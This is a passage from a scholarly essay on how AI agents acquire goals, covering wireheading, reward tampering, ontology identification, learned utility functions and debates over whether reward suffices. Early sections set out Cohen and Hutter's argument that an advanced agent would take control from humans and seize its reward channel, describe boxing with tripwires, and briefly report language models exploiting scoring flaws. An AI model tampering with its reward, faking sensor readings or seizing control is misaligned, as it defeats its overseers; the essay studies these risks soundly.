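6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game it is possible to win.

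The first four lead the agent to run the test and adopt the proximal hypothesis. The last two are needed to conclude that it would also take control away from humans to secure its reward.

The assumption about forming hypotheses is plausible for agents with broad tasks. Cohen's example is an agent that talks with depressed patients, which could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it were at least as good at working out what was causing a patient's depression. AIXI meets this assumption by definition, because its mixture includes every computable environment.

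AIXI also plans rationally under uncertainty, but other capable agents might not. Cohen has designed a "pessimistic" agent that violates this assumption, and he thinks that agents trained to stay close to human behaviour might violate it too. He gives a 40% chance, deliberately leaning towards optimism, that the assumption fails for at least 40% of the very advanced agents that incautious developers would run.

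Whether an agent is biased against the proximal hypothesis depends on its surroundings. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably be biased against it, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that involves the Earth, a computer and the memory cell that records the result. But an agent that works in the physical world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. He expects most economically useful agents to be of this kind.

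How much reward an agent would give up to test the proximal hypothesis depends on how likely it thinks the hypothesis is and how far ahead it plans. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step, could earn 1 per step if the hypothesis were true, and would lose 5 units of reward in total by testing it. If it gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.001, the expected gain from testing over $N$ steps is $0.001\times0.4\times N$, which exceeds 5 once $N$ passes 12,500. The agent would therefore run the test if it planned a million steps ahead, but not if it planned only 100. But if the proximal hypothesis needed a program 100 bits longer than its rival, AIXI would start with odds of about one in $10^{30}$ for it, and no realistic lifetime would make the test worthwhile. Either a short planning horizon or a strong simplicity bias can therefore block the argument. Cohen recommends short horizons as a way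 to cast doubt on the fourth assumption, though he expects many developers to want agents that plan far ahead.

A designer might also make the fifth assumption false by physically containing the AI. Cohen describes sealing an AI and its human operator in a box together for the length of a task, with tripwires that end the task if anything threatens the seal. This could support a theoretical argument that the agent cannot interfere with its reward, though he doubts that many developers would go to the trouble unless the law required it.

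The assumption about beating weaker opponents bears more on how dangerous the agent is than on what its goal is. Cohen and Hutter argue that if the assumption holds, the agent would compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth, because it could always use more to protect its camera from asteroids or meddling people. This resembles the survival result, except that the agent protects the channel as well as itself.

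The assumption about bias matters most to the question of what goal AIXI ends up with. AIXI always gives the proximal hypothesis some weight, but how much depends on the machine $U$ and on the complexity of the world around it.

### Treating reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that learns from reward without making reward its goal. The agent assumes that an unknown utility function $u$ scores states of the world, and it treats each reward as evidence about $u$. In chess, for example, a referee looks at the state $s$ of the board and sends the agent the reward $u(s)$. If the agent has tampered with its sensor, it may receive a different reward.

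The agent holds two sets of beliefs. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, taking any tampering into account. $C(u)$ is the probability it assigns to each candidate utility function $u$, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of the candidates that give $s$ the score $r$. $B(r\mid s)$ and $C(r\mid s)$ should be equal in any state where the sensor works properly. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, they differ, because the agent is certain that it will receive 1 but not that the state's true utility is 1.

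Treating reward as evidence about the utility function does not by itself stop an agent from manipulating its reward. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose the game. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1, and probability 1/3 to one that scores a loss at +1. Both score the neutral position at 0. The agent could lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss would convince it that losing is good, so it expects a utility of 1 from this plan and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always ranks actions as an ordinary reward maximiser would. After receiving $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the candidate utility functions that score $s$ at $r$, so its expected utility is $r$.

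They therefore add a constraint. The agent may take an action only if $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. Fixing the sensor before losing breaks this rule, since $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 while $C$ gives it only 1/3. Losing honestly is still allowed, but its expected utility is $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent chooses the neutral position. In general, the value of any permitted action becomes

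$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent no longer maximizes the reward it receives, so it gains nothing by faking it, but it can still learn from it. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should.

They tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, each a combination of one of five situations and one of four sensor settings. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. In most configurations of the experiment, the constraint left the other agent only states with a working sensor to choose from.

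The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the agent to have at least one permitted action. The designer must supply beliefs $B$ and $C$ that agree whenever the sensor works, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. They also assume that tampering does not happen by accident.

A further difficulty is that one candidate utility function could score each state by whatever reward the sensor reports. Everitt and Hutter note that this candidate fits every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the agent has tampered with the sensor. This is the proximal hypothesis in another form, and their agent would wirehead if it gave the candidate enough weight. The method therefore cannot separate message from referent by observation. The designer has to exclude the candidate or make it very improbable from the start, which amounts to building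 in the bias that Cohen and colleagues assume the agent lacks.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects that arguments of this kind misdescribe trained systems. He put the point in the title of an essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. AIXI maximises reward because the sum of rewards is part of its rule. In a trained neural network, reward belongs to the training procedure. One of the simplest training methods changes the network's parameters $\theta$ after each action $a$ by

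$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid\text{history})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, and a larger reward does so more strongly. This strengthens whatever process inside the network led to the action, but nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or to aim at it. A cleaning robot trained this way might come to pursue the removal of visible dirt. If it never covered its dust sensor during training, no reward would have reinforced doing so.

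Cohen accepts that a system could become superhuman at chess by trying to win, without trying to get reward, but he argues that broader tasks are different. His example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to find out what brings reward, then do more of it. He calls this deliberately optimising reward, and argues that an agent that finds the strategy effective in these games would consider it elsewhere too.

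Cohen's opponents answer that people start a new game with ideas about what counts as success and adjust them as they play. Cohen regards this as the same strategy he describes, but the two could lead to different behaviour. A player can use the score to learn what a game requires without wanting to hack the scoreboard. Everitt and Hutter's agent is a formal example of this distinction. Cohen's argument shows that a versatile agent must be able to learn from reward, but not that it would want reward for its own sake.

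The two sides also disagree about what human behaviour shows. People mostly do not try to maximise the reward signals in their own brains, and Cohen's opponents take this as evidence that systems trained by reward need not aim at reward. Cohen replies that humans are not pure reinforcement learners, since evolution also gave them innate desires. This reply weakens the comparison with humans but does not affect the point about the training formula.

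Developers and evaluators have reported since 2025 that some language models trained with reinforcement learning exploit flaws in how their work is scored. These reports don't settle the dispute, because training could reinforce such behaviour in a system whether or not the system aims at reward.

### What wireheading does to the orthogonality thesis

An agent that wireheads, or seizes its reward channel, can still be extremely intelligent and has a final goal, though a strange one, so it is an example of the orthogonality thesis rather than a counterexample. But wireheading does undermine Armstrong's use of AIXI to support the thesis, because AIXI with a dust sensor would pursue a high reading rather than clean floors.

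The argument by Cohen and colleagues goes a little further. One of the seven claims that Armstrong thinks a critic must accept is that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient intelligence to follow some goal G. If their assumptions held for every advanced reinforcement learner, this claim would be true of many goals about the outside world. Turner's objection and the chess example are both reasons to doubt that the assumptions hold so widely. Even if they did, the existence claim could survive, because an agent might get its goal in some other way. Everitt and Hutter define an agent that knows its utility function $u$ from the start and chooses the action with the highest value of

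$$V_u(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

If $u$ depends only on the position on the chessboard, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the sensor. Bill Hibbard similarly proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the world.

Wireheading therefore limits which goals AIXI can be given through its reward slot. The slot takes any rule for handing out rewards, but an agent that can control the reward channel will pursue the rewards rather than what they stand for. Wyeth and Hutter's variant, which accepts utility functions on histories, allows more goals, including the pursuit of knowledge. But Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker shows that the problem remains if the utility function depends only on observations. A function that also depended on actions could penalise programming the box, but the designer would have to know in advance which actions do that, and Everitt and Hutter consider this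 very hard to get right. The surest way to give an agent the goal of clean floors is to score the floors themselves, which requires a world model in which the designer can identify them.

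## The view that goals about external things depend on the model's concepts

To score the floors themselves, a designer first has to find them in the agent's world model. According to *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, AIXI offers no general way to do this. A designer can make AIXI maximise any direct function of what it senses, such as its reward or the number of red pixels in its camera image, but not a quantity in the outside world. On this view, a goal about external things needs a model with a suitable *ontology*, meaning the kinds of objects and states the model uses to describe the world.

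### Why AIXI has no variable for diamonds

A program stays in AIXI's mixture as long as it prints the right percepts, however it arrives at them. At the fork with the red and blue lights, one program might keep a variable for the colour of the bulb and compute the camera image from it. Another might contain a long table of pixel patterns and no variable for the bulb. If both always print the same images, no evidence can rule out just one of them. The goal "many red pixels" gets the same score under both, because they print the same pixels. But the goal "the bulb is red" has a value only in the first program.

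In Arbital's example, a program might predict AIXI's inputs well by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out what those inputs will be. To count the diamonds around AIXI, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the superintelligence and decode its thoughts, which might not include an estimate of the diamonds.

Diamonds are a useful test because they are easy to define. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The open problem is to specify a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. The goal is precise and computing power is plentiful, so the difficulty can't come from the vagueness of human values or from slow hardware. Asking AIXI for pictures of diamonds doesn't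 help, because it could have something take over its webcam and show it the pictures.

Ordinary software routinely deals with external things. A route planner receives only map data and satellite signals, yet it predicts when a real car will reach a real street. Its programmers know which variable stands for the street because they chose its vocabulary of roads and junctions in advance. A designer could try the same with AIXI by admitting only programs that use a fixed vocabulary.

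Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic. Its hypotheses are all universes made of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900, and every carbon atom is labeled 6. The instruction "count the 6s bound to exactly four other 6s" therefore measures the amount of diamond in every hypothesis. But the real universe is not made of classical atoms. Once the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the supposed simulation, and it is not obvious what it would do.

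The example also exposes a problem with separating beliefs from goals. The agent ranks an action $a$ by

$$\sum_i p_i\,U_i(a)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of universe $i$ and $U_i(a)$ is the utility of taking the action there. If some universe has the same utility whatever the agent does, its term adds the same amount to every action and cannot affect the ranking. Setting that universe's probability to zero has the same effect. An agent that doesn't believe in universes without classical carbon therefore behaves exactly like one that doesn't care about them. From behaviour alone, nobody could tell whether a designer had changed the agent's model or its goal.

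### Hibbard's two-step utility

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model. He takes the idea from his own motives. He cares about his dogs' happiness, and when he can't see them, he judges from his mental model that they are resting in the kitchen.

In the first step, the agent chooses the single model $q$ that best explains its history $h$:

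$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would produce the observations in $h$, given the agent's actions, and $\rho(q)=2^{-|q|}$ gives shorter models more weight. For instance, a model that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2 at each step gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8\times0.2\times0.8=0.128$. Hibbard uses probabilistic models, such as Bayesian networks that track a set of variables through time, so one model can replace AIXI's mixture of deterministic programs.

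In the second step, the agent scores what is going on inside the chosen model, $q_0$. If $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, the utility is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

The agent cannot observe $z$ directly, so it averages over the possibilities. If its model gives a probability of 0.9 that the floor is clean, and the goal scores a clean floor 1 and a dirty one 0, the utility is 0.9.

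This is still a function of the agent's history, so the step from percepts to external things requires inference but not a new kind of mathematical object. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *The Problem with AIXI*, a utility function restricted to a sensory channel must either be wrong or have "a second induction system hidden inside it". To tell from camera images whether the floors are clean, for example, the function would itself have to infer the state of the room. Hibbard's version makes this inference with the model the agent already has.

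### Why the agent leaves the delusion box alone

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can directly observe a true-or-false variable, which can be pictured as a lamp. Every four steps, a fair coin decides whether the lamp is on or off. The agent has a sensor that shows whether the lamp is on, but it can override the reading, which gives it a simple delusion box. At each step, the agent also guesses the lamp's state at the next step, and it scores 1 if it is right.

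During an initial training period, the agent's only aim is to learn a model. If it overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the reading returns to its earlier value. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the model needs a separate variable for the lamp. After training, the agent switches to its permanent goal, which refers to the lamp as "the environment variable that is observed".

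An agent that watches the lamp can guess correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, which depends on the coin. Its average score is $(1+1+1+0.5)/4=0.875$. If it overrides the sensor permanently, it no longer knows the lamp's state and averages 0.5, so it prefers to watch. If the goal were instead to match the *sensor reading*, an agent with the same model and planner could set each reading to equal its previous guess and score 1 every time.

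The designer doesn't have to list the forbidden actions in advance, because the agent learns which ones cut it off from the lamp.

The protection is limited, though, because the agent can work out from its model when the coin is due and so needs only one real reading in every four. It would neither gain nor lose by faking the other three. Hibbard notes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would not need to observe anything further. He also acknowledges that he has two examples and no proof covering a broad class of agents.

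He proves that an agent of this general type would not replace its own utility function, because it would judge any replacement by the function it already has. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain and that the environment cannot read or alter its program. It applies whether or not the utility function is based on a model.

### When the description matches nothing

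Hibbard distinguishes three cases of how a designer can state a model-based goal, depending on what she knows about the environment beforehand. In chess, she knows the environment completely and can write the goal directly in the model's terms. In the physical world, she knows something but has to let the agent learn the rest, so she writes a specification, such as a verbal description, a photograph or a table of numbers, that the agent will try to match to some structure in its learned model. If she knows nothing about the environment, she cannot write a model-based goal. Hibbard doubts that a reward signal avoids this problem, because knowing that a signal accurately indicates what the agent should do is already substantial knowledge about the environment.

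Hibbard's example of a specification is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard admits that a specification may match nothing or several things, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. He assumes that algorithms for the matching exist but does not describe them, and Arbital regards this step as unsolved.

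Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), he adds that the agent needs an accurate model, but that an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer to worries about bad predictions, but accuracy isn't enough. The program with the table of pixel patterns predicts the camera image perfectly, but a designer would find nothing in it that represents the bulb.

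*OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that constructs the goal and the model together. The agent is designed for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, and is given a list of available actions but not their effects. It infers objects, types and relations from what it observes, and it writes one program for how the environment changes and another for what earns reward. Its planner runs both programs forward. Since the agent writes both, the goal and the model can use the same terms. But the agent is trying to discover a goal that the environment already contains, whereas Hibbard's designer has a goal of her own to communicate.

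### Whose concepts the goal uses

A goal that comes from a person uses concepts from that person's model of the world. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, describes human values as functions of *latent variables*, which people infer rather than observe directly. Trees are latent variables in this sense, and so is another person's happiness. A woman may want a stranger she will never meet to be happy, and not merely to look happy. Her values are therefore about the actual world, but they are expressed in her concepts, some of which may not refer to anything real. If she wants ghosts to be happy, for example, it is unclear what a machine should do for her.

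The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. Wentworth presents it as a dilemma. An AI that plans with that person's model will make bad predictions wherever the person is mistaken. If it uses a better model, the variables that the person's values depend on may not be defined in that model.

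The same problem remains if the AI asks a person to judge outcomes. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A person might miss a genocide because none of the pictures shows it, and rank a world low only when its mass graves appear in news photographs. The AI might then conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news. If it asked her to rank its actions instead, she would have to predict their effects, which someone from a premodern society could hardly do for genetic engineering.

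A follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but the essay reports that many psychologists regard it as a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI might model all these phenomena in detail without a variable for depression. It would fail its patients if it only convinced them that they were cured, and it would treat them poorly if it relied on their cruder model of depression.

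Wentworth looks for a translation between the two models, and *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) offers an algorithm for finding such mappings. The follow-up objects that a good translation may not exist. It suggests that the AI should use models that people would trust, by their own standards, to track what they care about. A patient might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of her depression more than her own. Such trust seems reasonable when the psychiatrist has a public record, but it would be harder to form in a model that nobody can interpret.

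Wentworth thinks some concepts carry over from one model to another. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs in many places, and learning about one tree helps predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. If most of the things people care about are like trees in this respect, one description of a goal could work with many models.

Language models support this hope somewhat, since they can use words like "tree" and "depression" competently. But an AI can understand a goal without having it. Suppose an AI gets a reward whenever a person presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for the design of a safe power station. The AI may know exactly what she means by "safe" and still give her a design whose dangers she won't notice until after she has pressed the button.

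### Learned utility functions

A designer who cannot write a goal in the model's terms might train a utility function from examples, and for a complex goal she may have to. Suppose the goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. If she defines the utility function over the agent's observations, she has to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like through its sensors. The agent would also lose utility whenever it looked away from its paperclips, and a new camera could make the function useless. A function over the agent's internal states avoids these problems, but she would have to know in advance how a machine more intelligent than she is will represent a paperclip. Chess and Go avoid this difficulty because their rules define the possible positions and what counts as winning.

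To train a utility function, the designer collects examples of states with their scores and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a function $u_\theta(x)$ until it reproduces the scores. The function will usually be most reliable for states that resemble the examples. But the planner searches for the plan with the highest score, even if that plan leads to states unlike the examples, so it tends to find plans that the function scores too highly.

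Suppose a learned utility function for clean floors scores plans that actually clean the floor at 0.9 or less, but mistakenly scores one plan in a million at 1, such as spreading a white sheet over the dirt. A planner that considers 100 random plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one of these mistakes. A planner that considers ten million has a chance of more than 99.99%, and it will choose such a plan if it finds one. Both planners have the same utility function and world model, so better planning alone changes the agent's behavior from cleaning floors to hiding dirt.

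Errors in the world model cause similar trouble, even if the utility function is perfect. If the model wrongly predicts that dirt swept under a rug disappears, a planner with the goal of cleaning the room will tend to sweep dirt there. A planner with the goal of keeping the room warm might never encounter the error. The same fixed model can therefore be good enough for one goal and badly misleading for another.

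A designer can reduce these problems by making the learned function estimate its own uncertainty, by keeping the planner close to familiar plans, or by adding corrected examples after a failure. The first two methods also stop the agent from using some good plans that nobody has tried. An agent with a faulty utility function can still do much harm, because it can maximise that function coherently and may then skilfully pursue something nobody intended.

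### What the position denies

None of this shows that agents with goals about external things are impossible. Yudkowsky calls the diamond maximiser an open problem, and the agent with the lamp is a simple theoretical example that works. People also pursue such goals, as Hibbard does when he looks after his dogs. So the existence claim, that for nearly every goal there is a capable agent that pursues it, could still be true.

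The position counts against interchange, the claim that one unchanged world model serves every goal, at least if "serves" means that a designer can attach the goal to the model. Giving AIXI a goal about diamonds is difficult even though its mixture can predict what a scratch test or a laboratory scanner would report about a stone, and so in one sense contains a great deal of information about diamonds. If the designer defines diamonds by the results of those tests, the agent has a reason to fake the results.

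A defender of interchange could reply that a sufficiently good model must contain diamonds in some form, and that finding them is an engineering problem. The table of pixel patterns shows that accurate prediction alone does not guarantee this. The reply is more plausible for models that have to be compact, because a model that tracks objects can be much shorter than a table covering every situation. How far interchange holds for real systems would then depend on whether they learn to track the objects people care about.

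Even with a model like that, an engineer who wanted to retrofit a trained system, changing its goal and nothing else, would have to locate the new goal's concepts inside the model. If the system uses a learned utility function, she would also need new examples to train it. A function trained on one model's internal states would not generally work with another's.

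## The view that the objective shapes what is learned

An engineer can attach a goal about dirt only to a model that represents dirt, and whether a trained model does may depend on what its training rewarded. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and the abilities that go with it all serve one purpose, which is to help an agent get as much reward as it can from the world around it.

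"Reward is Enough" uses as its main example a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. To avoid hunger in a real wood, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. It needs no separate goal for perception or memory, because it would go hungry without those abilities. The reward can be very simple as long as the world is rich. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might study the tides, persuade people to help and found a company to collect more.

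Silver and colleagues expect abilities to arise from rewards that don't specifically target them, which is a stronger claim than that rewarding correct labels can produce perception. Their best evidence is the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames on its own from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that its defenders mostly assert that known solutions are consistent with it. This objection seems fair for the broadest version of the hypothesis. Go is far simpler than a natural environment such as a wood, and Silver and colleagues call the step to general intelligence a conjecture and offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

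### Shared abilities and shared knowledge

People could use this hypothesis to argue either that goals are interchangeable or that they are not. Silver and colleagues point out that a squirrel would need to perceive, move and handle objects whether its reward was food, survival or offspring. They write that the power to produce intelligence is often "orthogonal" to the agent's goal. If very different goals require the same abilities, an agent trained for one might seem ready for another.

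If abilities develop because they bring reward, an agent has little reason to learn things that bring none. Silver and colleagues note that a rich world contains far more potential knowledge than any agent can hold. Someone born in the Arctic has to learn about ice and polar bears, and someone born in Africa about savannah and lions. Their example varies the environment, but changing the reward could have a similar effect. Suppose a kitchen robot has room for 100 facts. Sixty of them, such as how the cupboards open, are useful both for keeping the kitchen clean and for helping its owner eat well. A robot rewarded for cleanliness fills the other 40 places with facts about stains, and one rewarded for healthy meals fills them with facts about nutrients. Although both robots can perceive, remember and plan, each would lack 40 of the facts it needed if their goals were exchanged.

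The same learning method mastered both Go and chess, but it developed different abilities in each, and the knowledge of Go did not carry over to chess. This isn't a clean test of changing only the reward, since the rules changed too. It does show why claiming that one learning method works for every reward is weaker than claiming that goals can be swapped freely into a fixed world model.

Subgoals provide the best case for interchangeable goals. An animal with one overall reward still has to forage, fight and flee, so its knowledge of its environment must serve all three. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) regard this ability to combine goals with knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Experimenters test for it by making an outcome no longer rewarding. For instance, they move the water in a maze and watch whether a rat still goes to the old place.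 The rat seems to be using a goal if it quickly stops going there, and following a habit if it keeps going.

Abel and Ho also explain why an agent needs to combine goals rather than finished behaviours. In their example, a rat knows the best route to a big cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best route by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might take it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals and plan again. Knowledge of the maze can therefore serve several goals when a stored route cannot. But a squirrel practises the subgoals that its overall reward calls for, so its knowledge might still be poor for a goal unrelated to food.

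### Several aims in one number

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects that a single number often cannot represent several competing aims. Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways, each scored out of 10 for speed and safety. Reckless driving scores 10 and 0, timid driving 0 and 10, and moderate driving 4 and 4. With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety, moderate driving always scores 4, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 5. No choice of weights will therefore make the taxi drive moderately, though many passengers would want it to.

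Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of aims and aversion to risk. A defender could draw on risk aversion here and set the taxi's reward at the end of each trip to the lower of its two scores. Moderate driving would then receive 4 and the extremes 0. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, but a single number can still represent the taxi's goal.

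Some priorities can't be expressed even this way. Suppose a passenger thinks that any reduction in the risk of death, however small, outweighs any saving of time. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent such an ordering. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which preferences require a reward with two components, where the agent compares the first and uses the second only to break ties. Probably few people have such preferences, since a passenger who did would never accept the slightest extra risk to save an hour.

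Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoidance of pain, and that no single brain signal combines them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) is sympathetic to this view but concedes that having several drives does not by itself rule out a single reward. A fixed function can combine the drives, and the agent's state can include whatever changes their relative importance, such as how long ago it last drank. The difficulty for a single reward comes from the form of some drives.

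Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that has observed only its current reward has no basis for adapting when that reward changes significantly. The cleaning robot described earlier weighed the energy it used against the dirt it left behind. If it had learned only the total penalty for each kind of clean, it could not work out what to do when energy became three times as important. It could compute the new totals at once if it had learned the separate penalties for energy and dirt.

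This objection is too strong for an agent with a world model, because such an agent also observes its battery gauge and the floor. Silver and colleagues allow for agents that predict their observations and use the predictions to plan. The objection does apply to an agent that learns only which actions bring reward, and it may apply to value-equivalent models, which are trained to keep only what they need to predict reward.

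### Rewards without memory

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. It is about which goals rewards can express, and is easy to confuse with reward-is-enough, which is about the abilities that arise when an agent pursues any one of those goals.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the reward hypothesis for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience and not on anything earlier. They prove that for some tasks no such reward exists. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in the two states. For a simple version, imagine a robot that passes through two rooms once each and should leave a lamp on in exactly one of them. Let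 $r_1$ be the reward for its choice in the first room and $r_2$ the reward for its choice in the second. Both acceptable plans must earn more than both unacceptable ones. But

$$[r_1(\text{on})+r_2(\text{off})]+[r_1(\text{off})+r_2(\text{on})]=[r_1(\text{on})+r_2(\text{on})]+[r_1(\text{off})+r_2(\text{off})]$$

The acceptable plans on the left have the same combined reward as the unacceptable plans on the right, so the acceptable plans cannot both be better. The problem disappears if the robot's state in the second room includes what it did in the first, since the reward can then depend on both choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a more familiar example, the desire to keep a promise, which rewards of this kind cannot easily express unless the designer carefully builds the relevant facts into the state.

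In another of their examples, a designer might want a guard robot that would hold its fire in an emergency, even if it never encounters one. Without an emergency, two robots that differ only in how they would respond to one have the same experiences and earn the same rewards, so no choice of reward can make the better robot score higher.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when preferences do reduce to a sum of Markov rewards. They start from an agent's preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, and require five axioms:

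1. *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
4. *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
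5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a fixed factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that experience.

The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function $u$ on histories. That is already enough for a reward of some kind. If a new experience $t$ follows history $h$, the agent can receive $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, the amount by which the experience raises the utility. But computing this may require a memory of everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, because it lets the utility of a history break into the reward for its first experience and the utility of what follows:

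$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The robot with two lamps violates the fifth axiom. If it chose "on" in the first room, it should prefer "off" in the second, and vice versa. Multiplying a preference by a factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove it, but cannot reverse it.

The passenger who puts safety absolutely first violates continuity, because no gamble that includes a fatal crash is as good as a slow, safe trip. Preferences under a budget can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest average speed that keeps average energy use within a limit. Plan A has speed 5 and exactly meets the limit, plan B has speed 10 and exceeds it by 1, and plan C has speed 0 and stays under it by 1. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if it uses C on half its trips, it prefers B to A for the other half, because B and C together average speed 5 and exactly meet the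 limit, while A and C average only 2.5.

People disagree about whether such cases reveal a fault in the goal or in using rewards to express it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the reward hypothesis a dogma because the hypothesis rules out aims that an agent cannot compare or measure on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues likewise distinguish being indifferent between an apple and a banana, which the completeness axiom allows, from having no preference at all between, say, justice and mercy, which it rules out.

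None of these results shows that a learned model depends on its goal, though the lamp example comes close. A model that represents only the current room would work for any goal about that room but fail for a goal about both rooms. AIXI avoids this limit because it remembers its whole history, and its environment can compute rewards from all of that history. An agent with limited memory has to choose what to remember, and what is worth remembering depends on its goal.

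### Rewards that users choose

Silver and Sutton (2025) changed the role of reward in a later essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They still expect agents to learn mainly from experience, and they mention the argument that a single reward could be enough for broad intelligence. But they acknowledge that an agent pursuing one fixed signal does not seem steerable towards whatever its users want.

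Silver and Sutton propose letting the reward depend on the user. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number as the reward. This number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or be her exam results if she asks to learn Spanish. The user can also say how satisfied she is, and the system adjusts the reward function accordingly. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with the user's feedback at the top level and measured signals from the world at the lower level.

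Silver and Sutton also suggest that the agent build a world model that predicts how its actions will affect the world. Before recommending a gym, a health assistant could predict the user's later heart rate and sleep. The same predictions could then serve several requests, which is closer to swapping goals freely than anything in the squirrel example. But Silver and Sutton want the model to predict reward as well, and this part would have to change with the request. An assistant that had spent years on fitness might also have learned little about how people pick up Spanish. They add that one can treat the user's feedback as a single overall reward, which makes the changing requests subgoals of one fixed goal, pleasing the user.

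Silver has since founded a laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe the planned system as learning everything from its own experience, without pre-training. Such a system would have no general model before it began pursuing rewards, so how far its knowledge depended on those rewards would be an especially pressing question.

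### Preferences as expectations

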